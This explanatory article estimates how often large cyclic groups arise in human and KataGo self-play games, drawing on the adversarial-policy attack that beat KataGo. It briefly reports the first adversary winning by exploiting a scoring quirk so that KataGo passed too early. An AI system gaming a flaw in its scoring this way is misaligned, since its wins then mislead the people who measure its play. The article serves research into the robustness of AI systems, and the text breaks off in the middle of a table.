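# How often large cyclic groups and other rare shapes appear in Go self-play and in human games

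## Large cyclic groups in Go and the attack that uses them

A large cyclic group in Go is a group of stones of one colour that form a closed ring with enemy stones inside it. Such groups became a research topic in 2022, when researchers trained a program solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program and far stronger than any human. The new program won almost every game. It steered KataGo into building a large ring of stones, surrounded the ring, and captured it while KataGo still rated its own position as winning.

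Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, report a suggestion from KataGo's creator, David Wu, that programs of this kind struggle to judge large cyclic groups, which are "normally very rare". KataGo learned Go by playing against itself, so it may have met too few of these groups to learn when they are safe. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, also write that the positions rarely occur in human games. Neither text gives a frequency.

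These rings may be rare because strong players avoid them as bad shapes, or because self-play training may never produce them. Nobody appears to have published a count of rings over a large collection of games, either human games or those that KataGo and the older open-source program Leela Zero play against themselves. The few available figures are an expert's estimates, and training experiments and test positions add some indirect evidence.

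### Capture, eyes and races

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 lines by 19. Stones do not move once played. Each player tries to surround more of the board than the other. *How to Play*, the British Go Association's guide for beginners, explains that capture depends on liberties, the empty points directly next to a stone along the lines. Stones of one colour on neighbouring points form a chain and share their liberties. When the opponent occupies a chain's last liberty, the whole chain is removed from the board. A group is a looser unit, made of stones that connect or can connect and that live or die together.

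A group is permanently safe once it has two eyes, which are separate empty spaces inside it. To capture the group, the opponent would have to fill both. A stone played in either one would have no liberties while the other stayed open, and the rules forbid a move that captures only one's own stones. A group that cannot make two eyes or break out is dead. Players usually leave dead stones on the board and remove them at the end of the game. Until then, they can come back to life if the stones around them are captured.

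Sometimes two groups that lack eyes surround each other, and each can survive only by capturing the other. Go players call this a capturing race, and they work out who will win simple ones by counting liberties. If both groups have four liberties, whoever moves first wins, but if one has four and the other five, the group with five wins no matter who moves first.

This section is about large rings that enclose enemy stones. A solid eye in the middle of the board is also a closed loop, of eight stones around one empty point, and such loops are very common in ordinary play. A search of game records for "cycles" would find one in almost any game unless it excluded these small loops.

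### False eyes and the two-headed dragon

A false eye is an empty point that looks like an eye but that its owner can be forced to fill. Suppose Black surrounds an empty point, but White holds enough of the diagonal points that Black's stones form two chains meeting only at that point. If White fills the other liberties of one chain, Black has to play on the empty point to save that chain, which removes the eye. The usual advice is not to count false eyes as eyes.

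A ring can live with two eyes that would be worthless in any other group. *False eyes and snakes*, a web page of annotated positions, distinguishes eyes that are false by their local shape from eyes that are false on the whole board. An eye is false on the whole board only when two distinct chains meet at the empty point. If the stones on either side of the point connect by a detour, they are one chain, so White cannot isolate either half and the eye holds. A ring provides this detour because its stones connect the long way round. Go players call a group that lives this way a two-headed dragon.

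A large cyclic group appeared in August 2016 in a Korean league game between the professionals Kim Jiseok and Choi Cheolhan. Kim's white group wound around a living black group and had no eye that a player would normally accept as real. It still lived, though Kim lost the game. Writing for the European Go Federation, Lin (2016) called this way of living "extremely rare" and thought most players would never see it in their own games.

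A ring can live as a two-headed dragon, but not every ring lives. A ring has enemy stones both inside and outside it, and if it cannot make two eyes of any kind or win a race against one of its neighbours, it runs out of liberties and is captured. A large ring is unsettled while its life is in doubt, and its fate can then decide the game. Many rings are never unsettled, because they already have two solid eyes elsewhere or the game is nearly over when they close. An estimate of how often rings occur therefore needs to specify whether it covers all large rings, only unsettled ones, or only two-headed dragons.

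### How the programs learn

KataGo and Leela Zero both follow the method of AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built to learn Go without human games. The program plays against itself, a neural network trains on those games, and the program uses the improved network to play the next round (DeepMind, 2017). Leela Zero is an open reimplementation in which volunteers' computers play the games and upload the results. For each position, its training files store the current board and the seven before it, how much the search explored each possible move, and the winner of the game.

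The network has two main outputs. The policy prediction assigns a probability to every possible next move, and the value prediction estimates who will win. A tree search uses both to read ahead. It starts from the current position and walks repeatedly down a tree of possible continuations, adding one new position at the end of each walk. The number of positions it examines before a move is its number of visits, and more visits mean stronger play. At every branch, according to Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, KataGo's search follows the move *c* with the highest value of

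$$V(c) + 1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1+N(c)}$$

Here *V(c)* is the average evaluation of the positions already examined beyond the move, *P(c)* is the move's policy probability, and *N(c)* is its number of visits so far. The sum runs over all the moves available at that branch. The second term steers the search towards moves with a high policy probability and few visits. A move with a tiny policy probability gets few visits unless its evaluation is good. Search can thus correct the network's mistakes, but the network's output also determines which moves the search examines.

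Training after each game moves the network's policy prediction towards the search's distribution of visits and its value prediction towards the actual winner. This feedback comes only from positions the program itself reached. If rings hardly ever occur in its games, or occur only when they are obviously safe, the network gets little or no correction on the dangerous ones.

Wu's method does include deliberate exploration. On a quarter of turns in the main training run, KataGo blended its policy probabilities with random noise, three parts policy to one part noise, and guaranteed the noisy moves a minimum number of visits so that the search could find unexpected good moves. On the other turns it ran a quick search with exploration switched off and played as strongly as it could. This noise can turn up a surprising single move, but a large ring takes dozens of moves by both players.

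That run lasted 19 days and produced 4.2 million games. The later networks that the researchers attacked had trained for the equivalent of over 15,000 days on a single high-end graphics processor, roughly thirty times as much computing as the original run. A general shortage of games is therefore unlikely to explain the blind spot.

### Building and capturing the ring

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary, a program whose only purpose is to beat one fixed opponent, called the victim. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of those games. When it searched ahead, it predicted the opponent's replies using KataGo's policy instead of its own. It trained first against an early, weak KataGo network, then against stronger ones, and then against KataGo with more and more visits.

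The first adversary exploited a quirk of computer scoring by getting KataGo to pass too early. The researchers blocked this with a hard-coded rule and trained again. The second adversary, trained with about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, found the cyclic-group attack.

One game that the team's Go expert analysed shows how the attack usually proceeds. The adversary played White against KataGo, which used 1,600 visits per move.

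White opened poorly, and before move 10 KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90%; a strong human would have agreed. At move 20 White began to build a compact block of four stones in one quarter of the board, which by normal standards was dead. Elsewhere White stayed near the edges and let KataGo take the centre. From move 74 White began to use the block. Over more than a hundred moves it closed in from outside on the black stones in the top left, while those stones linked up into a ring around the block. Until White's move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. The expert judged that someone who had played for only a few months might have found the saving move. KataGo played elsewhere, and the game continued for another 109 moves, though the result was no longer in doubt.

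Kellin Pelrine, the expert on the team, learned the method from the adversary's game records and carried it out by hand. In his game against KataGo at 100,000 visits, the inner group was in place at move 36. By move 95 he had arranged the board so that KataGo's best move was to fill the last gap in the ring. He had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210. KataGo's mistake came after it closed the ring, when it played as if the ring were safe although it still had time to rescue it or capture part of the encirclement.

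In the games KataGo lost to the adversary, its predicted chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, then fell sharply, often only one move before the capture.

The win rates below are for the adversary against the strongest KataGo network of the time, without the hard-coded passing rule.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
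| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and at 10 million visits a single move can take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The last two rows rest on only 50 games each, and 36 wins in 50 is compatible with a true rate between about 58% and 84%. The downward trend is still clear. One possible cause is that more search helps KataGo judge rings correctly. Wang and colleagues point out that more search may also make KataGo less likely to form a ring, which would improve its results without improving its judgement. All of these figures predate December 2022, when KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training.

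The adversary built rings, and won, only on boards of at least 12 by 12 lines. Wang and colleagues list default settings for KataGo's training under which about 11% of games take place on smaller boards, so a rate per self-play game is not quite comparable with a rate per human game on the full board.

The adversary beats KataGo but is otherwise a weak player, so its wins clearly don't come from general skill. A member of the team who was a novice at Go beat it by 36.5 points with one colour and 65.5 with the other. On KGS, a public Go server, it played more than 2,300 games in a month and settled at around 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. It was at some disadvantage there because it predicted its human opponents' moves as if they were KataGo's.

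The team's expert examined ten games that the adversary lost to KataGo. In every one, the adversary had produced a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four, it could have captured the ring but did not. In the other six, KataGo broke through the encirclement, mostly with moves that any player far ahead might make to tidy up the game. The sample is small, but it suggests that rings are easy to reach from an empty board, even against a superhuman opponent, once one player is aiming for them. In ordinary games neither player aims for a ring, and any that forms is a by-product of other plans.

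## How often cyclic groups appear in human game records

To count the rings that form as by-products of ordinary human play, a program needs a rule it can apply to every position, because a fixed list of shapes would miss many of them. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a later study of attacks on KataGo, describes adversaries whose rings differ from the original one. One ring is larger and oblong, and others surround blocks of different shapes, although the shape inside makes little difference to correct play. In every case, stones of one colour separate part of the board from its edge, and a program can test for that directly.

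### How a program can find a ring

To look for black rings, the program starts from every point on the edge of the board that has no black stone and spreads along the lines, through empty points and white stones but not through black ones. Any non-black point it cannot reach lies inside a black enclosure. The program keeps an enclosure only if it contains white stones and meets a minimum size. It then repeats the test for White with the colours swapped. It checks the position after every move because a captured ring would be missing from the final position.

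Starting from the edge excludes the most common enclosures in Go, in which a player walls in an enemy group against a side or a corner. These are not rings, because the edge completes the wall. The minimum size excludes small eyes. A white stone inside an enclosure needs at least one liberty to stay on the board, so without a size limit the scan would accept a two-point eye with one dead stone in it. A limit of nine points, the area of a 3×3 square, removes most cases like that but keeps a ring around a small dead block, as in the attack on KataGo. Rings around a living group are always larger, since a group with two eyes in the middle of the board takes up about a dozen points.

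The count also depends on whether the stones of the ring may join diagonally. If the program spreads only along the lines, diagonal joins are enough to stop it, so 12 black stones can enclose a 3×3 area, with three on each side and the corners empty. If the program also spreads diagonally, it gets out through the empty corners, so Black needs a solid ring of 16 stones. Enclosing a rectangle of *a* by *b* points takes 2(*a* + *b*) stones with diagonal joins and four more with solid ones.

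An opponent can sometimes cut a diagonal join. To separate the black stones at a missing corner, White has to occupy two points, one inside the ring and one outside. If White takes one, Black can usually connect at the other. If White cuts all four corners, the 12 stones become four separate chains of three. They still enclose the area, and the looser scan still counts them as a ring, but they may no longer live or die together. *Worms and Dragons*, part of the documentation for the older open-source program GNU Go, similarly distinguishes chains, which it calls worms, from looser groups, which it calls dragons.

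A scan could also look for rings with one stone missing by placing a stone on each empty point in turn and repeating the test. This would catch fights in which one player saw the danger and left the ring open. It would also add many harmless positions, because the test would flag gaps that nobody meant to fill.

### Setting aside rings that are already safe

Unsettled rings are the most interesting, so the scan also has to recognise rings that are certain to live. David Benson's 1976 algorithm finds the chains that the opponent could never capture even if their owner passed on every turn, a condition Go programmers call unconditional life.

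For Black, the algorithm begins with all the black chains and all the regions that black stones enclose. A region is vital to a chain if every empty point in the region is a liberty of that chain. The algorithm then repeats two steps until nothing changes:

1. Discard every chain that has fewer than two vital regions left.
2. Discard every region that touches a discarded chain.

The chains that remain are unconditionally alive.

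In an ordinary group with one real eye and one false eye, the main chain touches both eyes, but the stones on the far side of the false eye touch only that eye. Those stones have one vital region, so the algorithm discards them. It then discards the false eye because the eye touches them. This leaves the main chain with one eye, so the algorithm discards that chain too.

If the group forms a ring of two chains that meet at two empty points, each chain touches both points and so has two vital regions. The algorithm removes neither chain, and the ring is unconditionally alive although both of its eyes look false. The algorithm therefore handles a two-headed dragon correctly without a special rule.

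A program that counts cyclic groups has to run Benson's algorithm when a ring closes, and again after each later move, to find out whether the ring's life was ever in doubt. If it ran the algorithm only on final positions, it would discard every completed two-headed dragon, and those are the rings that commentators find remarkable.

The algorithm is also very strict. KataGo's scoring rules use it to decide which stones to remove as dead at the end of a game. Gleave and colleagues show a position in which the rules leave three black stones inside White's area on the board, though any human would call them dead, because the stones could live if White never answered an attack. Most groups that players regard as safe in the middle of a game also depend on their owner answering an attack at some point, so they fail Benson's test until late in the game or until the end. A scan that removes only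 unconditionally alive rings will therefore keep many that no player was worried about.

KataGo's own evaluation would be the obvious tool for sorting the rest, but KataGo is unreliable on exactly these positions. A strong human player, or a program that reads out capturing races exactly, would have to judge them. Each choice in the definition changes what the scan counts:

| What the scan counts | Effect on the count |
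|---|---|
| Any closed loop of stones | Finds a loop in almost every game, because of eyes |
| Loops around at least one enemy stone | Drops empty eyes but keeps small eyes with dead stones in them |
| The same, with at least nine points inside | Drops most eyes but keeps rings that the opponent can cut |
| The same, with solid joins only | Drops rings that can be cut, and also some real rings whose chains meet at an eye |
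| Rings not unconditionally alive when they close | Drops only those whose safety is already beyond doubt |
| Rings whose fate was really in doubt | Leaves the fewest, and needs human judgement |

### David Wu's estimate for human games

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a scan of this kind for human games. The closest thing to a figure is from Wu, who guessed in an online discussion of the attack in early 2023 that under 0.1% of natural games contain a large ring whose safety nothing else guarantees. He also had the impression that high-level professional events produce a notable case only once every few years, and that Go commentators usually treat it as news.

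Wu knows both the program and the professional scene well, but he hedged both statements and did not present either as a count. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, he also wrote that such rings are so rare in professional games that it is hard to find enough natural examples to train a network on.

The two statements describe different rates. A frequency of 0.1% means one game in 1,000. If professionals play *N* games a year and a notable case comes up every *T* years, then notable cases occur in a fraction 1/(*NT*) of games. With one case every three years, that fraction would reach 0.1% only if professionals played about 333 games a year. Japan, China and South Korea each have hundreds of professional players, so the real total must be much higher. The table gives the implied rate for three assumed totals, which are round numbers chosen for illustration.

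| Assumed games per year | One case every 2 years | One case every 3 years | One case every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.033% | 0.02% |
| 3,000 | 0.017% | 0.011% | 0.007% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.003% | 0.002% |

Every entry is below Wu's bound by a factor of 2 to 50. He was speaking only of high-level events, which suggests that the upper rows are the relevant comparison.

The two statements can still both be true, because notable cases are a much narrower category than unsettled rings. Someone has to be watching, recognise the shape and think it worth reporting. A ring that was in danger for ten moves before connecting to a neighbouring group, or that its owner gave up in a trade, would attract little attention. If professionals play 3,000 games a year and commentators pick out one unsettled ring in ten, a notable case every three years corresponds to an overall rate of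 about 0.11%, roughly Wu's upper bound. If they pick out half, the rate is nearer 0.02%. Nobody has measured that share, and it affects the answer more than anything else in the calculation.

### Documented professional games

Andries Brouwer, who maintains *False eyes and snakes*, lists five professional games in which a group's life depended on an eye that looked false. He calls these ring-shaped groups circular snakes.

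| Date | Players | Event | How the ring lived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 June 1967 | Kang Cheolmin and Yoon Kihyun | Youth cup final | One proper eye and three globally false ones |
| 5 November 1969 | Ishigure Ikuro and Shinohara Masami | Oza preliminaries | The ring was a single chain, so a false-looking eye could not be cut off |
| 3 November 1988 | Nakano Hironari and Hotta Seiji | Honinbo preliminaries | One proper eye and one or two locally false ones |
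| 20 August 2016 | Kim Jiseok and Choi Cheolhan | Korean league | Two eyes, at least one of them locally false |
| 23 September 2019 | Ueno Asami and Ichiriki Ryo | Ryusei final | A second eye won through a ko |

A ko is a position in which the players could take a single stone back and forth forever. The rules forbid an immediate recapture, so before retaking, a player must make a threat elsewhere that the opponent has to answer. In the 2019 game, a pair of kos on the right side of the board gave White an endless supply of such threats, so White was sure to win the ko that decided the second eye.

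A scan limited to solid rings would probably miss at least two of the five. In the forum thread *Okjib hwal(Korean term for living without 2 complete eyes)*, Brouwer explains that a globally false eye, where two distinct chains meet, can still count. It is actually false only if some of the stones around it are left with one liberty once the opponent has filled the group's outside liberties. The ring in the 1988 game has a globally false eye that still counts, so its stones form at least two chains that meet only at that eye. The 1967 group has three such eyes.

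All five groups on the list survived because Brouwer was collecting groups that live on a locally false eye. Rings that were captured would not qualify, nor would rings that escaped by winning a capturing race, so the list can't be used to estimate how often professionals lose a ring. At an assumed 3,000 games a year, five games in the 53 calendar years from 1967 to 2019 would be about three two-headed dragons per 100,000 games. This rate is best treated as a minimum, because the list is unlikely to be complete.

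The list of circular snakes may be incomplete. Brouwer added the 2019 game to the forum thread saying he had "just noticed" it, and the list has no games between 1988 and 2016. By comparison, published lists contain nearly 60 professional games since 1967 that officials declared void because repeating kos made them impossible to finish, more than ten times as many as the circular snakes. But void games are easier to find, because anyone can search for the word "void" in the result, while a collector has to look at the board to find a circular snake.

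Even a ring that people notice can cause confusion. In the same thread, a forum member describes watching the 2016 game in Beijing with professionals and strong amateurs. He suggested at move 118 that the unusual shape might appear, and it did at move 136. Another member reports that a commentator on Korean television took the result to be a seki, a standoff in which two groups live because neither player can safely attack the other. That member disagreed, since Kim's ring did not depend on a standoff with any black group. The distinction affects the score, because points inside a seki do not count under Japanese rules. A third member asked whether a single black move would have killed the 1969 ring, and Brouwer replied by asking him to imagine the group with all its outside liberties filled. Anyone who tried to count rings by searching commentaries would face the same uncertainty, and would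 have to search for several names, including "two-headed dragon", "circular snake" and *okjib hwal*.

Lin thought that most players would never see a two-headed dragon in their own games. If a keen amateur plays 5,000 games and is more likely than not to go without one, the rate must be below about 0.014% per game, or one in roughly 7,200. Lin was reviewing one game and offered no data, so this rough estimate only shows that his impression and Wu's second statement are of the same order of magnitude.

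### What game collections leave out

A researcher could count cyclic groups in two main kinds of source. GoGoD, a curated archive of professional games, holds on the order of 100,000 records. Online servers keep far more games, but these range from beginners' games to fast games between professionals.

Curated archives contain only the games someone chose to publish. *A double ko seki in a game between two professional 9-dans*, a forum thread about another rare shape, mentions an unusual professional game from 1974 that was not published until 1989. One contributor wonders, without evidence, whether rivalry between two Japanese Go organisations contributed to the delay. Delays and omissions matter little for common patterns, but a few missing games could noticeably change the count of an event that may occur ten times in an entire archive. Editors may also favour spectacular games, which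 would make rare shapes look more common than they are.

Official records also cover only a small part of what professionals play. Go Magic, a Go teaching site, reports that the professionals Ke Jie and Park Junghwan had met 33 times in official games and many more times online, under pseudonyms. Ke estimated that he had played more than 20,000 online games since learning Go at six. If unsettled rings occur in 0.01% of games, his online games would contain about two, and at 0.1% they would contain about 20. Many of these are presumably fast games, in which players have less time to avoid an awkward shape, so even a complete archive of them would not give the rate for slow tournament play.

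Resignation also distorts the records. A player who sees that a ring is lost will often resign if the game depends on it, and the record then ends with the ring still on the board. A program that looked only for captured rings would miss such games. It should count every ring that closed and then check whether the ring's owner had a lost position at the end. Resignation also prevents some rings from forming, because they tend to form late. Kim's ring formed around move 136, so a game resigned at move 120 would end too early to produce one like it.

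Since late 2022, deliberately made rings have also contaminated game archives. The KGS archive includes about 2,300 games in which the adversary steered towards rings throughout. If only 5% of them contained a large ring, that would be 115 games, as many as 115,000 ordinary games would produce at a natural rate of 0.1%. Human players have since learned the attack, and Gleave and colleagues report that many enthusiasts have used it to beat strong programs. A count of natural rings should therefore cover only games between humans, and games from before the attack became known are safest.

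### What pattern-frequency studies can add

Several researchers have counted patterns in large collections of Go games, but they have not counted cyclic groups. Much of this work tests Zipf's law, the observation that an item's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank in a list ordered from most to least common. For example, the second most common word in English appears about half as often as the most common.

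*The game of go as a complex network* (2011) sorts moves into 1,107 types by the stones immediately around the point played, and compares professional games from Japan's Honinbo, Meijin, Judan and Kisei tournaments with amateur games. In all of them the frequencies of the move types follow Zipf's law with an exponent of about 1.06, and the curves for the four professional tournaments are almost indistinguishable. At this scale, amateurs and professionals play the same common shapes at very similar rates.

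A window this small cannot show a ring. The smallest solid ring that the scan above would accept, 16 stones around a 3×3 area, just fits along the border of a 5×5 window. The 2011 study cites earlier work that found Zipf's law in 5×5 patterns too, but a table of those patterns would be a poor way to find rings. Each point can be empty, black or white, so there are 3²⁵, or about 847 billion, possible patterns, and only 3⁹, or 19,683, of them have a complete black border. Most rings that matter are too large for a 5×5 window, which also wouldn't show whether a ring has liberties or eyes elsewhere.

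Other studies count whole positions instead of local shapes. *Weiqi games as a tree* (2015) treats game records as a branching tree and examines Zipf's law in openings. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that popular opening moves in chess and Go follow a power law for both experts and amateurs. It finds a similar distribution in AlphaZero's self-play games and concludes that the law comes from the rules of the game, not human choices.

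An idealised game shows why. Suppose that players choose at random from *b* moves on every turn and can never reach the same position by two different routes. After *d* moves there are *b*ᵈ possible positions, and each occurs in one game out of *b*ᵈ. When all positions are ranked by frequency, the ones at that depth rank somewhere around *b*ᵈ, so their frequency is roughly one over their rank. In real games, players choose some moves more often than others, which smooths out the steps in frequency between one depth and the next.

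These studies cannot provide the missing count for the same reason. By the time a large ring closes, often after more than 100 moves, almost every position is unique. No particular ring position is likely to occur twice in an archive, so its rank is uninformative. Measuring how often rings appear requires the combined frequency of an enormous number of different positions, which Zipf's law gives no way to calculate. The similarity between amateur and professional games also can't be assumed to hold for rings, because two groups of players could use the same local shapes equally often and still differ greatly in how often those shapes join up around an enemy group.

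### How many games a count would need

Suppose that someone ran the scan on 10,000 human games and found no unsettled ring. The true rate could still be as high as about 0.03%. If each game independently contains such a ring with probability *p*, then the chance of finding none in *n* games is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the upper end of a 95% bound:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

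For 10,000 games, this comes to 0.03%. Finding no cases in 3,000 games would be enough to support Wu's figure of less than 0.1%. Supporting a rate of 0.01%, which is near the middle of the table above, would take 30,000 games with no cases. If the true rate were 0.01%, there would still be about a 37% chance of finding no cases in 10,000 games.

One ring in 10,000 games would be compatible, at the 95% level, with any rate between about 0.00025% and 0.056%, a more than 200-fold range. The typical relative error of a count of *k* rare events is about 1/√*k*, so an estimate accurate to around 20% needs about 25 cases. At a rate of 0.1%, that takes 25,000 games, which GoGoD could supply. At 0.01%, it takes 250,000, so the researcher would have to include online games and accept the differences in playing speed and strength.

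These figures assume that the games are independent, but games in an archive are not fully independent. The same players appear many times, some may favour styles that lead to rings, and a collection from several sources may contain duplicates. The real uncertainty would therefore be somewhat larger than the formula gives.

If 0.01% of games contain an unsettled ring, 100,000 games would include about ten. If the program also wrongly flagged one game in 1,000, it would add about 100 false alarms, which a strong player could check by hand. Missed rings are harder to detect, because nobody would look at the games the program didn't flag. A researcher could estimate how many it misses by running it on games known to contain rings, such as Brouwer's five professional games or the much larger set of the adversary's games against KataGo.

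## How often cyclic groups appear in KataGo and Leela Zero self-play

KataGo's training games would be a much better place to count cyclic groups than any human archive. There are tens of millions of them, and they are played to a scored finish because KataGo trains on which player finally owns each point. Human games often end in resignation. So far, the only figures for the training games are estimates based on Wu's judgement.

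### The surviving KataGo games

KataGo's training history lists three runs on private machines: a seven-day run in February 2019, the 19-day run described in Wu's paper, and a run of 157 training days between December 2019 and June 2020. A public archive holds the networks and training data from all three. The fourth run, kata1, continues from the end of the third. Volunteers' computers have played its games since 28 November 2020, and its website publishes the networks and lets visitors replay games. When the run had 1,271 contributors, its statistics page showed 73,631,538 training games and 3,687,873,315 rows of training data.

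A row is one position with the search's move preferences and the game's outcome. The figures work out to about 50 rows per game, far fewer than the number of moves, because, as Wu explains, KataGo records only the turns on which it runs a full search. In the 2019 run, those were a quarter of all turns. If kata1 kept that share, its games averaged about 200 moves.

The number after the "d" in a network's name appears to count the rows of training data behind it. The name of the final network from the 19-day run includes d241840887, and Wu's paper gives 241 million training samples for that run. The name of the network that Wang and colleagues attacked ends in d2898845681. The count also seems to carry over from one run to the next. The third run ended at about 1.23 billion, and adding the 3.03 billion rows that the KataGo project reported for kata1 in April 2024 gives 4.26 billion, within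 2% of the number in the name of a network from May 2024.

This numbering makes it possible to count the kata1 games played before December 2022, when a small share began starting from positions that already contain a ring. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* identifies the last network from before that change, whose name includes a count of 3.06 billion rows. Subtracting the third run's 1.23 billion leaves about 1.83 billion rows from kata1, or roughly 36 million games. A few of those games may also have unusual starts, because Wu was already explaining the purpose of custom starting positions in 2021. The last 40 days of the third run also used some outside data.

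In *Long cycles in AI play?* (2021), a forum thread about games that repeat the same positions, a member asked how to find such games in KataGo's database. Wu advised waiting for bulk downloads and then searching the files for the result "Void". Cyclic groups have no such label, so they can't be found this way.

Researchers who need examples of rings have so far taken them from sources other than self-play. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), which tests how well different networks judge rings, takes its 24 test games from the adversary's wins and losses against KataGo. These games can't be used to estimate how often rings arise when neither player is trying to form one.

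### Where the variety in self-play comes from

A network that always played its top-rated move against itself would produce nearly the same game every time. KataGo's training therefore adds randomness in several places, and each affects the chance of a cyclic group differently.

**Noise.** The noise that KataGo blends into its policy on full-search turns comes from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random shares that add up to one. Wu's settings concentrate most of it on about a dozen moves, chosen afresh each turn. A move that receives a tenth of the noise gains 2.5 percentage points of policy probability, since noise makes up a quarter of the mixture. The guaranteed minimum for the move is then

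$$n_{\text{forced}} = \sqrt{2 \times P \times N}$$

visits, where *P* is its probability after mixing and *N* is the total number of visits so far. With *P* at 0.025 and *N* at 600, that is about five visits. Five visits can uncover a strong reply that the network had overlooked, but they can't reveal a plan that pays off forty moves later.

KataGo also removes the forced visits from the training data unless the move turned out to be good, which stops the network from learning to imitate random moves. As a result, the network normally doesn't learn to play an odd move that would have been the first step towards a ring. Such a move might still be played, but the next move towards the ring would be as unlikely as before.

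If a ring needed five particular moves from one player and noise supplied each with a probability of 1%, all five would occur in about one game in 10 billion. The statistics page above covers fewer than 100 million games. Real rings need less luck, because most of their stones are played as ordinary good moves. Noise could plausibly supply the last stone that closes a ring, or the cut that prevents one.

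Temperature is a setting that flattens or sharpens a set of probabilities. KataGo raises each policy probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results, so a *T* above 1 gives unlikely moves a larger share. Wu used 1.03 in 2019, which raises a move with 1/500 of the favourite's probability to about 1/420. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports a value of 1.5 for the early part of the game in recent training, which would raise the same move to about 1/63. This produces many different openings, but rings usually close much later, often after move 100. The effect on rings is therefore indirect: a varied opening can lead to a middle game with more weak groups in the centre, and so perhaps to more rings.

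In self-play, KataGo also uses a temperature when it picks its move from the search results. It leaves out a more cautious way of choosing moves that makes it stronger in matches, because Wu found that this method slowed learning. Training games are therefore slightly looser than KataGo's match games, and a count of cyclic groups in training games wouldn't necessarily apply to match games. The kata1 archive includes a separate set of rating games, which measure the networks' strength, so counts from the training and rating games could be compared.

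KataGo varies komi, the number of points White receives for moving second, along with the rules on repeated positions and on whether a player may capture their own stones. None of these changes makes a ring more likely by itself, but an unusual komi could do so indirectly because it leaves one player behind from the start. Wu notes that strong players simplify when they are winning and look for complications when they are losing, and rings come from complicated fights in the centre. KataGo's *Releases* mention added parameters for setting komi more flexibly in self-play and a plan to use them in the public run. Comparing ring frequencies across komi values would test the idea directly.

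**Board size.** All of KataGo's runs have trained on many board sizes. In its recent settings, 53.6% of games are on 19×19, and 7.8% are on boards smaller than 12×12, where the adversary never managed to build a ring. The small boards therefore lower the number of rings per game, but they have less effect on the number per row of training data because their games are shorter. If the length of a game is proportional to the area of the board, 19×19 games supply about two thirds of all rows. KataGo's early networks trained on a different mix, which Wang and colleagues copied for their adversary, with only 35% of games on 19×19.

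Each of KataGo's separate runs from 2019 began with random moves, and the first networks played poorly. Games between very weak players probably contain many strange shapes, including rings. But KataGo discards old data as it trains, so these early games are gone by the time a network plays well enough to learn which rings are safe.

Only the games seeded with ring positions put large rings on the board by design.

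### What Wu has claimed about the training data

Wu attributes the blind spot to KataGo having learned a simple way of counting liberties that goes wrong when a group loops back on itself. In *Ars Technica article about go*, he wrote that such a method works on "99.9%+ of the data in natural games". Elsewhere he wrote that it works in more than 99.9% of cases, in the same discussion as his 0.1% estimate for natural games.

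These two figures are the same estimate, since if fewer than 0.1% of games have a troublesome ring, a method that fails only on those rings is right in more than 99.9% of games. Wu supported the first figure with his impression of professional games, then applied it to KataGo's training data. KataGo may well produce rings at a different rate from professionals, because it is much stronger, plays fast moves on most turns of its training games, and plays on boards of different sizes.

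He also wrote that even when the simple method should fail, the ring often lives anyway, since its false-looking eyes may count or it may have plenty of liberties. The network's prediction is then right for the wrong reason, and training doesn't correct it. So fewer positions would expose the error than contain a ring.

Early in 2023, Wu reported that starting a few tenths of a percent of self-play games from ring positions had dramatically shifted KataGo's predictions within two months. He concluded that the natural frequency must have been "much less than tenths of a percent". This reasoning is sound for unsettled rings, but it gives only a rough upper limit. Seeded games start with a dangerous ring on the board, while a natural ring may already be safe when it closes. Seeded games could therefore teach the network more than the same number of games with natural rings, so the natural rate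 for rings of all kinds could be higher than the comparison suggests.

Wu was over 70% confident that the network's design and the scarcity of data together explain most of the problem, though he allowed that he might have the details wrong. He has since said that self-play explores ordinary capturing races reasonably well, but that rings are too rare in self-play for the network to learn them well. He has run KataGo's training for years and is well placed to judge this, but he has not published a count to support it.

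### How many ring positions the network trains on

KataGo trains on a sliding window of recent rows. New games push the oldest rows out. An appendix to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* gives the default formula for the size of the window, *m*, once the program has produced *N* rows in total. With the terms rearranged, it is

$$m = m_0\left[1 + \frac{0.4}{0.65}\left(\left(\frac{N}{m_0}\right)^{0.65} - 1\right)\right]$$

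where *m*₀ is the starting size, 250,000 rows. The exponent of 0.65 makes the window grow more slowly than the data, so it covers a shrinking share of the whole.

For the network that Wang and colleagues attacked, *N* is about 2.9 billion:

1. *N*/*m*₀ is about 11,600.
2. Raising that to the power 0.65 gives about 438.
3. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by 0.4/0.65 gives about 269.
4. Adding 1 and multiplying by 250,000 gives about 67.5 million rows.

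The window would so hold about 2.3% of the rows produced by then, or about 1.33 million games at kata1's April 2024 average of 50.8 rows per game.

If one row in 10,000 showed an unsettled ring, the window would contain about 6,750 such rows, or about 675 at one in 100,000. But Wu's estimate is a share of games, and a game with a ring doesn't show it in every row. If a ring's fate stays in doubt for 40 turns and a quarter of turns are recorded, about 10 of the game's 50 or so rows show the unsettled ring. A rate of one game in 10,000 is then about one row in 51,000.

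| Rate of unsettled rings | Rows in the window, if the rate is per row | Games in the window, if the rate is per game | Rows from those games, at 10 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (Wu's upper bound) | 67,500 | 1,330 | 13,300 |
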